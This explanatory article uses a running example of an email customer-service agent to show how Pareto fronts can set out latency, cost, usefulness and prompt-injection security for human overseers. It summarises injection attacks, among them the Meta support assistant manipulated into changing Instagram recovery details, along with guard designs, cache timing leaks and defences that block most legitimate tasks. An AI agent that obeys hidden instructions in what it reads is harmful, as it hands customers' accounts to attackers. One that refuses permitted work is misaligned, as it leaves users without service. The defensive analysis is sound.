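# Latency, security and cost trade-offs in AI systems: can Pareto fronts show them to human overseers?

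## What is a Pareto front, and what could it show an overseer?

A firm setting up an AI system usually has to trade off speed, cost and protection against attack. The Pareto front is a standard way to display such trade-offs in multi-objective optimisation, the branch of mathematics concerned with pursuing several goals at once. It is the set of available options for which switching to any other option that improves one measure makes at least one other measure worse.

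Suppose the firm uses an AI agent for customer service. An agent is a language model with access to software tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. This one reads customers' email and can act on their accounts, for example by issuing a refund or changing a delivery address. Before it goes live, someone has to approve its set-up. This could be a risk officer inside the firm, an outside auditor or a regulator. We call each of them an overseer, meaning a person or body that must approve, audit or correct a deployment without having built it.

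The agent needs protection because strangers can write to it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that an AI system reads, and the system may follow them as if they came from its operator. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at AI assistants as well as human readers. The harm is greater when the assistant can change things. According to Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms*, Meta acknowledged in 2026 that attackers had taken over Instagram accounts by persuading its AI support assistant to change the recovery details. The attackers reportedly asked it directly instead of hiding instructions, but the assistant had the same kind of power over accounts as the firm's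 email agent. Meta has since fixed the flaw.

The firm can add guards, components that detect or block attacks. A guard might be a filter on incoming mail or a second model that checks what the agent is about to do. Guards take time and money to run, and they sometimes block honest customers.

### Configurations and objectives

A configuration is one complete way of running the system, including the model, its settings, its guards and its permissions. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026), which compares agents for software developers, treats each combination of model, agent design and prompt as a separate configuration and measures its accuracy, energy use and delay.

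The choice of configuration can greatly affect cost, delay and quality. *Rethinking Query Optimization for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) sampled 10,000 ways of running a single pipeline of AI agents, varying only which models did the work and where they ran. Cost ranged from $0.01 to $2.04, delay from 42 to 216 seconds, and the quality score from 0.76 to 0.95. Neither of these comparisons measures resistance to attack.

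An objective is a measured quantity that the firm wants to make as small, or as large, as possible. For the email agent there are four. One is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent fails to complete correctly (the opposite of its usefulness, so that smaller is better in every column). The others are the delay per task, the cost per task and the attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that achieve their aim. Suppose the firm has six configurations to choose from, with these invented numbers:

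| Configuration | Failed legitimate tasks (%) | Delay (s) | Attack success rate (%) | Cost (cents per task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no guard | 10 | 4 | 30 | 2 |
| B: small filter | 14 | 5 | 26 | 3 |
| C: checking model at each step | 12 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| D: strict permissions | 35 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| E: filter plus larger checker | 16 | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| F: refuse everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Configuration D is fast because the agent stops early on anything it has no permission to do, but this also makes it fail more than a third of its legitimate tasks. Configuration F is an agent that does nothing. No firm would run it, but it is always available, free, instant and perfectly secure.

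### Dominance and the front

One configuration dominates another if it is no worse on any objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of available configurations that no other available configuration dominates.

In symbols, let X be the set of available configurations, and let f₁(x), f₂(x), f₃(x) and f₄(x) be the four measurements of a configuration x, all of them quantities to make small. Then x dominates y when

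fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y) for every i, and fⱼ(x) < fⱼ(y) for at least one j,

and the front is

P = { x ∈ X : no y ∈ X dominates x }.

Emmerich and Deutz (2025), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, illustrate the definition with cars. A BMW that costs 50,000 euros and reaches 210 km/h dominates a Lincoln limousine that costs 60,000 and reaches 130. A VW Beetle at 3,000 euros and 120 km/h neither dominates the BMW nor loses to it, since it is cheaper and slower. Emmerich and Deutz call such a pair incomparable. (Strictly, they use "front" for the measured values and "efficient set" for the options behind them. With six configurations that all have different values, the distinction makes no practical difference.)

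The name comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who in 1906 described a state of society in which any small change must make some people better off and others worse off. *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization* (Ehrgott, 2012) found that the name entered the mathematics of optimisation only around 1970, about two decades after Tjalling Koopmans, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker had laid the foundations without using it.

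Six configurations make fifteen pairs. The quickest way to compare them is to sort the configurations by failed tasks, because one can dominate another only if it fails no more tasks than the other.

- A fails the fewest tasks, so nothing dominates it.
- C has only A ahead of it. A lets through 30% of attacks against C's 9%, so A does not dominate C.
- B has A and C ahead of it. A has the higher attack success rate, and C is slower and more expensive. Neither dominates B.
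- E has A, C and B ahead of it. A and B both let through more attacks than E. C has fewer failed tasks (12 against 16), less delay (12 seconds against 13), a lower attack success rate (9% against 10%) and a lower cost (7 cents against 8). C therefore dominates E.
- D has A, C, B and E ahead of it, and its attack success rate of 4% is lower than any of theirs.
- F has all the others ahead of it, and beats every one of them on delay, attacks and cost.

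The front is therefore A, B, C, D and F. The margin between C and E is narrow, and with real measurements a few more tests might reverse part of it. *Natural Language Query to Configuration for Retrieval Agents* (2026) warns that noise in a small sample can add a configuration to the front or remove it.

Computing the front removes only one option, E, but nobody has to decide how many cents a saved second is worth, or how many failed tasks a blocked attack is worth, to remove it. People with different priorities among these four measures can agree that the firm has no reason to run E.

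The front does not determine which of the other five to choose. Emmerich and Deutz write that once the front is known, "a final decision has to be made". F is also on the front, so being on it does not make an option good. "Pareto-optimal" sounds like praise, but a firm could truthfully apply the term to an agent that refuses every request.

Whether an option is on the front also depends on which other options are listed. Only C dominates E, so E would join the front if the supplier withdrew C's checking model and E's checker remained available. New options can also push old ones off. In *Rethinking Query Optimization*, one balanced set-up cost $0.64 per run and took 58.9 seconds. The researchers then rebuilt one step so that a cheap model handled it by default and an expensive model took over only when confidence was low. This cut the cost to $0.44 and the delay to 57 seconds at the same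 quality, so the new version dominates the old one. A front drawn before that change could have been correct for the options compared, but it would have missed this better one.

The front also depends on which columns are included. Without the attack column, A dominates B, C and E, and the front shrinks to A, D and F. B and C, two of the configurations that add a guard to stop attacks, would then look wasteful. Without the column for failed tasks, F dominates all the others.

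### Turning several objectives into one

To get from five configurations to one, the firm has to bring in its priorities. A common way is scalarisation, which means any rule that turns several objectives into one number to optimise. The usual rule is the weighted sum: multiply each objective by a weight, add the results, and pick the configuration with the lowest total. In symbols, the firm minimises

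s(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + w₃f₃(x) + w₄f₄(x), with every weight wᵢ greater than zero.

With all four weights at 1, C scores 12 + 12 + 9 + 7 = 40. D scores 44, A 46, E 47, B 48 and F 100, so C wins. With the same measurements, A wins with 31 if the firm halves the weight on attack success. If it doubles that weight instead, D wins with 48, one point ahead of C.

The weights are exchange rates. Setting them all to 1 means that the firm would accept one more percentage point of successful attacks to save one cent per task or one second of delay. Few people would defend that rate if asked directly, and it changes if the firm switches from seconds to milliseconds without adjusting the weights. With positive weights, the winning option is always on the front, but some points on the front may not win under any weights.

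Published work differs on whether to reduce a front to a single answer. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* computes a front for each pairing of task and hardware, then uses a balanced score to recommend one configuration from it, which is convenient for a developer who wants a default. *AEP* (2026), a paper on cooperation between AI agents, first restricts the options to those that meet a safety condition, then aims to map the whole front among them, on the grounds that a fixed scalarisation would mean "baking in a universal operating point" for deployments with different priorities. The second approach has an advantage for an overseer, because a single recommendation already reflects someone else's judgement about how much of one objective to give up for another.

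### What the overseer is approving

*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that "human oversight" usually refers to staff who monitor an AI system while it runs. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) take a wider view in *Keeping an Eye on AI* and distinguish at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops individual outputs, as when a radiologist fixes an error in an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight examines behaviour across many cases and leads to redesign or retraining. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, is one reason for the interest in defining these roles.

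Approving the email agent's configuration belongs to the systemic and compliance layers. This differs from reviewing the agent's replies one by one, and there is some evidence that people review single actions less carefully over time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users of Claude Code, its programming agent, who stop paying close attention to what they are approving after enough permission requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission requests.

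That figure alone is weak evidence, since most of the requests probably concerned harmless commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. A test with dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax, a software vendor summarising Anthropic's results, reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, while an automatic classifier blocked 937. It also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, compared with the 3% of single actions they reject. Anthropic published its comparison in support of a product change that reduces manual review, so it had an interest in the outcome. Still, the gap between plans and single actions is what one would expect if people examine a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones.

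Approving a configuration is a large decision of this sort, because the overseer does so only once and the configuration then applies to every email the agent handles. How well the overseer decides depends heavily on what they can see.

Suppose the firm reports only that it chose B. It could truthfully add that B has a filter, that the filter lowers the attack success rate, and that B lies on the Pareto front. These statements sound reassuring but would not help the overseer judge the choice.

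With the table, the overseer can compare B with C. B is 7 seconds faster and 4 cents cheaper per task. C completes slightly more legitimate tasks and stops far more attacks. Of every hundred attempted attacks, 26 succeed against B and 9 against C. At 10,000 legitimate tasks a day, C costs $400 more and completes 200 more tasks. The overseer can then ask the firm why saving 7 seconds per task and $400 a day is worth 17 more successful attacks in every hundred attempts. The firm may have a good answer, perhaps that its customers give up after a few seconds or that attackers rarely write to it. But the firm keeps the $400 while its customers lose their accounts, which is a reason for someone outside the firm to hear the answer. This comparison doesn't show whether people would weigh such a table sensibly.

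*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. An overseer who hears only "we chose B" may well have the power to refuse, but lacks epistemic access because they don't know what a refusal would gain or lose. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) records the criticism that human oversight can serve merely to legitimise imperfect systems, and this criticism applies to an approval given without that knowledge. If the firm had chosen E, the same overseer could have unknowingly approved a configuration that is worse than C on all four measures, with no way to detect the problem.

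## Why do latency, security and cost pull against each other in AI systems?

In the email agent's table, moving from configuration A to configuration C cuts the attack success rate from 30% to 9%, but it triples the delay and more than triples the cost. Conflicts like this arise mainly because protection usually requires extra computation, which takes time and money, though some protection costs very little. Others arise when a firm saves money by letting customers share a machine or stored results, which can slow the service or make attacks easier.

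### Larger models, longer reasoning and batching

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. It writes one token at a time, and each one requires a calculation using the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A larger model usually needs more calculation per token, so it costs more and takes longer to answer. Longer reasoning has the same effect, because the model writes out its working before it answers. If the email agent's model writes 50 tokens a second, a 100-token reply takes 2 seconds. If it first writes 500 tokens of reasoning, the customer waits 12 seconds and the firm pays for 600 written tokens instead of 100.

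In these cases delay and cost rise together, and the firm usually accepts both to get better answers. Batching, or processing several requests at once, lowers the cost per request but increases delay. A machine that handles one request alone spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, and batching lets a single fetch serve several requests.

Suppose a machine costs 0.1 cents a second and takes 4 seconds to process one email, so each email costs 0.4 cents. Processing eight emails together might take 6 seconds, after a 1-second wait for the batch to fill. Each email then costs 0.075 cents, less than a fifth as much, but each customer waits 7 seconds instead of 4. Modern serving software reduces the wait by letting requests join a batch that is already running, but a busier machine still works more slowly on each request.

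### Guards that call another model

An agent works in steps. It proposes an action, such as looking up an order, receives the result and then proposes the next action. Many guards work in series with the agent, which means that the agent has to wait for the guard to approve each action. If a task has n steps, and each step takes the agent a seconds and the guard g seconds, the total time is

T = n(a + g).

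The guard therefore adds ng seconds, and this delay grows with the length of the task. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured it in *StepGuard* for a guard model that checks each action before the agent carries it out. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and personal tasks with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. Each check took about 600 milliseconds and tasks averaged 4.22 checks, so the guard added 2.53 seconds per task, or 7.24% of the total task time.

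Two other guards, ShieldAgent-THU and TS-Guard, took 896 and 916 milliseconds per check on the same set-up. Each has 7 billion parameters, compared with StepGuard's 4 billion. StepGuard also wrote shorter verdicts, so its smaller size probably explains only part of the difference in latency.

The overhead can be much larger. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 41 papers on defences and tested eight defences on an agent running OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini. The slowest was Task Shield, which asks a model whether each proposed action serves the user's request. With it, the agent took 3.11 times as long as it did undefended. Melon, which runs the agent again with the user's request hidden to see whether it would still take the same actions, took 1.92 times as long.

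Melon was faster than Task Shield even though it used more input tokens (213% of the undefended agent's, against 178%). Task Shield used far more output tokens (274%, against Melon's 155%). A model can read many input tokens at once but has to write its output one token at a time, which probably explains much of the difference in speed. Suppliers often charge different prices for input and output tokens. A guard usually raises both delay and cost, but the two therefore need separate columns.

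*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate check. Each time a tool returns something, such as the text of an email, the system pauses the agent and records what it is about to do. It then reruns the step with any instructions removed from the email. In another rerun, it replaces the user's request with a test prompt, to see what the email can make the agent do without the user's request. These reruns have no effect outside the system. If the agent no longer plans the same action once the instructions are gone, the email was probably causing it. AgentSentry then removes the instructions and lets the agent continue with the cleaned text.

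This more than doubles the time for honest users. With Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the agent, tasks without an attack went from 17.09 to 37.95 seconds on average, and from 4,654 to 11,698 tokens. Tasks under attack went from 26.37 to 50.10 seconds, a proportionally smaller increase, because stopping an attack also saves the work the agent would have done for the attacker. The attack-free figure matters more to most firms because most of their email is honest. In return, none of the 949 attacks that Zhang and colleagues ran on each of three models succeeded. These were standard attacks, not ones written to beat AgentSentry.

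A guard can reuse the served model's internal calculations instead of running as a separate model. *PGuard* (2026), by Alibaba's AAIG group, describes a small classifier that does this. It scores risk as the text comes out, and can save time by scoring every few tokens instead of every one. The classifier added 3.6% to the cost of serving text and 1.9% for inputs that include images. Running a second large guard model raised the cost to as much as 2.7 times the original.

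However, PGuard mainly detects harmful content and is weaker at detecting the hidden instructions that threaten the email agent. On the prompt-injection part of Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 3, its variants had F1 scores between 0.42 and 0.70. F1 accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. A firm should therefore not expect to stop hidden instructions in email with only 3.6% overhead.

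### Sending easy work to cheap models

A router sends each request to one of several models, typically a cheap one for easy requests and an expensive one for hard requests. In *Rethinking Query Optimization*, routing a single step this way cut costs by almost a third. The risk is that the firm's protection then depends on which model receives an attack.

Models differ greatly in how readily they follow hidden instructions. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested four models as undefended agents on the same set of attacks:

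| Model | Attack scenarios that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1 |

Kashyap and colleagues ran each scenario five times and counted it as a success if any run succeeded, so a single attempt would succeed less often than these figures suggest. They describe all four models as frontier models, so choosing an advanced model does not guarantee resistance.

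Suppose the firm sends four-fifths of its email to a model as vulnerable as GLM-5.2 and the rest to one as resistant as Claude Opus 4.7. If attacks divide in the same proportions, about 47% succeed. But attackers can write short emails with simple questions, which will probably go to the cheaper, more vulnerable model. If all the attacks go there, 57% succeed, so an average over ordinary traffic would understate the risk.

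Firms can also use routing to decide which responses get a slower check. *PGuard* includes a test in which the built-in classifier screens every response and passes only suspicious ones to a slower guard that reasons about them. On a set of ordinary requests, the classifier flagged 0.215% of responses, which cut the slower guard's work by about 99.8%. The slower guard can correct the classifier's false alarms, but it never sees the attacks that the classifier misses.

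### Shared caches and protected memory

Many requests to a model begin with the same text. A provider can store the calculations for that opening and reuse them, which is called prompt caching. This saves money and makes replies start sooner. However, if customers share a cache, one who gets an unusually quick reply can infer that another customer recently sent a request with the same opening.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested for this kind of sharing by comparing response times statistically. It detected caches shared between users at seven providers, including OpenAI. Several providers changed their caching after the researchers reported the findings to them.

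A provider can close the leak by keeping a separate store for each customer, but it then loses the saving when two customers send the same text. The firm could avoid most of that loss for the email agent by sharing only the stored calculations for its standing instructions, which are the same for every email and contain nothing about customers. The table in the first section would not show this leak if all the test attacks behind it are prompt injections.

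Some processors have protected memory, which keeps data encrypted while a program runs so that even the company that owns the machine cannot read it. When the model runs on a graphics processor (GPU), this protection adds time mainly because data must be encrypted as it moves between the GPU and the main processor. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of throughput, the amount of text processed per second, on Nvidia's H100 GPUs. The loss shrank as batches and inputs grew. On ordinary processors, throughput fell by less than 10% and delay rose by less than 20%.

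These overheads are modest for a firm that does not trust its cloud provider. But an agent running in protected memory would still follow an instruction hidden in an email. Adding this protection to configuration A would make it slower and more expensive without changing its 30% attack success rate.

### Why these overheads cannot be ranked

The figures for the guards, from 3.6% for PGuard to 311% for Task Shield, measure different things, so ranking the guards by them would mean very little.

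| Defence | How it works | Overhead | Where measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield, tested by Wang and colleagues | A model checks each action against the request | 311% of undefended time | Whole tasks, GPT-4o-mini as agent |
| AgentSentry, from Zhang and colleagues | Reruns the agent's next step with changed inputs | 17.09 to 37.95 seconds | Whole attack-free tasks, Qwen3-Max as agent |
| StepGuard, from Zheng and colleagues | A small guard model checks each action | About 600 milliseconds | One check, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as agent |
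| *PGuard* | A classifier reads the served model's internal calculations | 3.6% more serving cost | Text requests on a fully loaded server |

A guard's share of task time depends on how slow the system was without it. StepGuard adds 2.53 seconds per task, which is 7% of the total on AgentDojo, where a task takes about 35 seconds. Configuration A of the email agent takes 4 seconds per task. If it needed the same number of checks, a task would take 6.53 seconds, and the guard would account for 39% of that. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise 7% to a customer for whom the share would be 39%.

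A single defence can perform very differently from one model to another, so a ranking of defences made on one model may not hold for another. Tool Filter limits the agent to the tools that a task seems to need. In AgentSentry's tests, it let through 5.58% of attacks on average with GPT-4o as the agent. With Qwen3-Max, it stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 6.19% of attack-free tasks, compared with 85.57% without the filter.

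The researchers also had different interests. The AgentSentry, StepGuard and PGuard papers report the developers' measurements of their own systems, while Wang and colleagues tested defences built by other groups. To compare the guards fairly, a firm would have to run them all on its own agent, with the same hardware, tasks and attacks.

### Protection that adds little delay

Permission rules can work without a model. If the email agent has no access to the refund system, it cannot issue a refund, so nothing needs to check whether one is legitimate. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested this on a group of six agents that analyse financial documents. Each agent could use only the tools its role required. The researchers set these limits before the agents started, so enforcing them added no delay. The limits stopped every attempt in the tests to use a tool outside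 an agent's role.

The rules did less against other attacks. Instructions hidden in material from outside tools still succeeded in 34% of attempts, down from 43%, and attacks typed directly into the user's input were as successful as before. Paul and Nandy therefore combined the rules with three other defences:

- A digital signature proves which agent sent a message, at 3 milliseconds per message.
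- A filter examines each message for hidden instructions, at 12 milliseconds.
- A monitoring agent watches for unusual patterns of communication. It runs alongside the others, so they do not have to wait for it.

The added delay totals 225 milliseconds for a workflow with 15 messages, or 4.7% on top of 4.8 seconds. Overall attack success fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. The monitoring agent adds no delay, but the computing power it uses still costs money. Paul and Nandy used a fixed set of attacks and give no rate of completed tasks, so it is unclear how much legitimate work the defences blocked.

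Kashyap and colleagues put their guard, Argus, in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program must go through the kernel to open a file or connect to another computer, so the wording of a hidden instruction makes no difference there. Argus works out from the user's request which files and addresses the task needs. It allows matching operations immediately and holds risky ones that do not match. If it decides an operation is illegitimate, it stops only the command responsible, and the agent can try another way.

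Argus took an average of 21.2 milliseconds to attach to an agent. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across the four models, while attack success fell by an average of 28.6 points. Kashyap and colleagues conclude that the overhead is too small to notice, but the 21.2 milliseconds are a one-off startup delay. When its rules cannot settle whether to allow a risky operation, Argus sends the decision to a language model and holds the operation until it gets an answer. The reported figure excludes that wait, which could be far longer. The evidence supports low delay for operations that the rules can settle, but there is little evidence about the delay for others.

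### Improving on everything at once

Improving one objective has to worsen another only when the system is already on the Pareto front. If the firm were running configuration E, which C dominates, it could improve on all four measures by switching to C.

Real guards show the same thing. On AgentDojo, Zheng and colleagues compared StepGuard with ShieldAgent-THU on the same agent:

| Measure | ShieldAgent-THU | StepGuard |
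|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (%) | 18.1 | 1.2 |
| Legitimate tasks completed (%) | 85.3 | 90.7 |
| Guard time per task (s) | 5.25 | 2.53 |
| Tokens written by the guard per task | about 1,460 | about 825 |

StepGuard is better on every row of the table, so a firm that replaced ShieldAgent-THU with it for this kind of work would lose nothing on those measures. But on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, neither guard dominates the other. ShieldAgent-THU had the lower score for harmful actions (1.3 against 3.4), but the agent completed only 18.7% of harmless tasks under it, compared with 52.8% under StepGuard.

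Better engineering can also reduce how much a guard slows a server without weakening the guard. Before optimisation, one version of PGuard reduced the server's output by 4.6–5.3%, depending on the model. Its developers cut the loss to 1.5–2.0% by combining small calculations, stopping the server from waiting for risk scores and skipping scores that nobody would use. When a supplier says that security makes its service slow, an overseer can reasonably ask how much of the delay comes from the protection itself and how much from inefficient engineering.

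### Why some defences are faster than no defence

Two of the defences that Wang and colleagues tested appeared to save time. Tool Filter took 84% of the undefended agent's time, and Progent, which enforces permission rules on tools, took 79%. They attribute this to early refusal, where the defence ends a task as soon as something looks suspicious, which shortens the average task. Progent blocked nearly all attempts to switch the agent to an unauthorised tool, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell below 30%.

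Refusing early should save tokens as well as time. That explanation fits Tool Filter well, since it also used fewer tokens than the undefended agent. It fits Progent less well, because Progent used slightly more tokens (104% of the input and 111% of the output), so something else may have contributed. A few simpler defences, such as marking outside text with special symbols, also took 94–97% of the undefended time, but differences that small could easily be chance.

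The tasks in this test required the agent to act on what it found along the way, for example by following the steps in a file that the user named. Wang and colleagues judge that 34 of the 41 defences they surveyed cannot support such tasks without human help, because they treat only the user's original request as a legitimate source of instructions. The email agent's whole job is likewise to act on what customers write, so a rule that ignored every request in an email would stop the attacks but also prevent most of the agent's work.

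Early refusal also explains the 3-second delay of configuration D, whose failure rate on legitimate tasks is 25 percentage points higher than A's. If the agent refuses those extra tasks almost at once and takes A's 4 seconds over the rest, the average is 0.75 × 4 = 3 seconds, as in the table. Customers get completed tasks no sooner from D than from A, even though D's average delay is a second shorter. This is one reason to give usefulness its own column. The firm could also report the delay for completed tasks separately, which would be 4 seconds for both configurations.

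## Which measurements belong on the axes?

Delay, security and cost are not enough to describe a configuration, because an agent can score well on all three by doing very little. Without the column for failed tasks, configuration F, which refuses everything, is the only one left on the email agent's front.

The firm could remove F by hand, but the front would still be misleading. Configuration D, with strict permissions, takes 3 seconds per task, lets through 4% of attacks and costs 2 cents. A costs the same but is slower and lets through more attacks, while B, C and E are worse than D on all three measures. D therefore dominates the other four. An overseer who saw only these three measures would have good reason to approve D, even though it fails 35% of its legitimate tasks.

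Any guard can lower the attack success rate by blocking more of everything, which can also save time and money, as with the defences that end tasks early. Usefulness has to be an objective because no other measurement in the table penalises a guard that blocks too much.

### Security, efficiency and utility

In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose the Security-Efficiency-Utility framework for testing guards, where utility means usefulness. They study jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content it would normally refuse. The email agent faces a different attack, but testers can measure its guards in much the same way.

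The security measurements are the attack success rate and the share of attacks that get past the guard. These differ because the model may refuse an attack that the guard missed. If 40 of 100 attacks get past the guard and the model refuses 31 of them, the attack success rate is 9%. A firm that plans to switch to a more obedient model should pay attention to the 40% that get past the guard, because the new model may refuse fewer of them.

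For efficiency, the framework subtracts the model's own delay and memory use from those of the guarded system:

extra delay = T(guard + model) − T(model)

extra memory = M(guard + model) − M(model)

T is the average response time, and M is the peak memory use on the graphics processor. The measure of utility is the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the guard wrongly flags or blocks.

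The subtraction suits a comparison of several guards on one model, but a firm choosing between complete configurations needs the totals. Suppose a light guard adds 1 second to a model that takes 12, and a heavier guard adds 3 seconds to a model that takes 4. The light guard adds less delay, but customers wait 13 seconds with that configuration and 7 with the other. Memory matters to a firm that runs its own processors, while for a firm that rents a model it affects only the price.

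A count of false positives also misses some failures that the share of failed tasks includes. D's permission rules do not classify any email as an attack, so the count could be zero while the agent fails a third of its tasks. A guard can also let a legitimate request through but spoil it, for example by deleting a sentence that the agent needed.

Few researchers measure everything that such a table needs. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, examined 92 papers that propose or test defences for agents:

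| What the papers report | Papers | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Security, usefulness, tokens and delay together | 18 | 19.6 |
| Security and usefulness | 23 | 25.0 |
| Security and computing cost | 15 | 16.3 |
| Cost only in qualitative or theoretical terms | 36 | 39.1 |

An overseer therefore cannot usually build a four-column front from published results, even leaving aside the differences in tasks and hardware between papers.

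### Delay and cost

An average can hide long waits. If 90% of emails take 8 seconds and 10% take 48, the average is 12 seconds, the same as for an agent that always takes 12. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends reporting the median and the tail latency, which is usually the delay that only 5% or 1% of requests exceed. A guard that sends doubtful cases to a slower check may barely change the average but greatly increase the tail latency. Measuring tail latency takes more data, because only five emails in a test of 100 lie beyond the 95% mark.

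The way testers send requests can also hide delay. Suppose emails normally arrive once a second and the agent freezes for a minute. A test program that waits for each reply before sending the next email records a single delay of 60 seconds. In real use, about 60 emails would have arrived during the freeze and waited about 30 seconds on average. Krishnamachari calls this error coordinated omission. Testers can avoid it by measuring each delay from when the email was due to be sent, even if the program sent it later.

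They also have to decide whether to measure latency to the first word or to completion. People who chat with a model care about the time to the first word, because they can start reading while it writes the rest. Suppose a reply takes 2 seconds to write and a guard then needs half a second to check it before the user sees any of it. The guard raises the time to completion from 2 seconds to 2.5, but it raises the time to the first word from almost nothing to 2.5 seconds. For an agent that changes a delivery address, time to completion is the better measure.

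Cost per task and cost per completed task can also rank systems differently. A and D both cost 2 cents per task, but dividing by the share of tasks completed gives 2.2 cents for A and 3.1 cents for D. Cost per completed task therefore partly reflects usefulness, but not enough to replace the column for failed tasks. If the only objectives were delay, attack success and cost per completed task, A would return to the front, but D would still dominate B, C and E.

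Neither figure includes the cost of dealing with failures. If staff handle each failed task at a cost of $2, the total cost per task is 22 cents for A, 31 cents for both B and C, and 72 cents for D. D is then no longer one of the cheapest configurations.

### Attack success and usefulness under attack

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability (*Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026). That probability depends on what counts as success, on the attackers' goals, knowledge and abilities, and on how the testers combine repeated attempts. Two rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities and if the tests measure them accurately.

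Repeated attempts can make an attacker much more likely to succeed. Suppose each attack on configuration C has an independent 9% chance of success. An attacker who tries ten times then succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or 61%. If instead 9% of attack texts always work and the rest never do, sending the same text ten times leaves the rate at 9%. A single-attempt rate of 9% is consistent with both cases, so a firm whose attackers can keep trying should test repeated attempts as well.

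The attack success rate also depends on the stage at which testers count a success. Shahriar and colleagues cite WASP, a benchmark for web agents, where up to 85.7% of attacks succeeded at an intermediate stage but only 16.7% succeeded end to end. Either figure could be listed in a table as "attack success rate".

Someone also has to judge each result. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automatic evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two of Meta's Llama models under one type of attack. Depending on the evaluator and the model, the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two of the evaluators even disagreed about which model was more vulnerable:

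| Judge | Llama 2 (%) | Llama 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5 | 7.7 |

The HarmBench classifier missed many successful requests for misinformation, while OpenAI's tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. A single person supplied the human labels used as a reference, so they may be wrong too. The email agent's results are easier to check, because the firm can look in its account records to see whether a refund went out or an address changed, and doesn't need a model to judge whether some text is harmful.

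Measured security also depends on which attacks are used, since a guard may stop every attack in an old collection and still fail against one written to beat it.

Usefulness can also be measured with or without an attack in progress. A guard that abandons a task whenever it finds a hidden instruction blocks the instruction, but the customer's request fails too. An attacker who wanted only to disrupt the service would therefore succeed. The running example counts failures in ordinary traffic, which would not reveal this weakness. Among 66 papers that studied threats to agents and reported attack success or a similar measure as their main result, Shahriar and colleagues found only 19 that also reported usefulness under the same attack.

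### How many axes to use

A plot with two axes can hide a good option. Ng, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, measured cost, delay and quality for 11 ways of running a system that searches companies' financial filings. Quality is a score for how well the system ranks its top five results, with 1 as the maximum. Two of the configurations were:

| Configuration | Cost per query | Quality | Delay (s) |
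|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini with a structured prompt | $0.0123 | 0.7665 | 23.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $0.0133 | 0.7627 | 17.0 |

On cost and quality alone, GPT-5-mini dominates Llama 4 Maverick, and the front has five members. Adding delay as a third objective puts Llama 4 Maverick on the front too, because it is 6.1 seconds faster than GPT-5-mini. Someone who needs quick answers would miss Llama 4 Maverick on a plot of cost against quality.

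The comparison is weaker because Ng and colleagues calculated time and cost differently for the two models. For GPT-5-mini, they combined the time and money spent on ranking documents and ranking passages within them. For Llama 4 Maverick, they divided the totals from the passage stage by the number of tasks. Some of the 6.1 seconds may come from this difference. An extra axis helps only if the testers measure every configuration the same way.

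Adding axes causes the opposite problem. A new objective can easily bring a configuration onto the front, but it can remove one only if that configuration tied with another on all the old objectives. C dominates E on all four of the firm's measures, but E would join the front if the firm added memory use as a fifth measure and E used slightly less than C. A supplier can therefore call its product "Pareto-optimal" if it adds just one measure, however minor, on which the product comes first.

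Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, work out how quickly dominance becomes rare. Take two random options and m independent objectives, with no ties. The first option is better on any one objective with probability 1/2, so it is better on all of them with probability (1/2)ᵐ. The second option has the same chance, so the probability that one dominates the other is

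2 × (1/2)ᵐ = 1/2ᵐ⁻¹.

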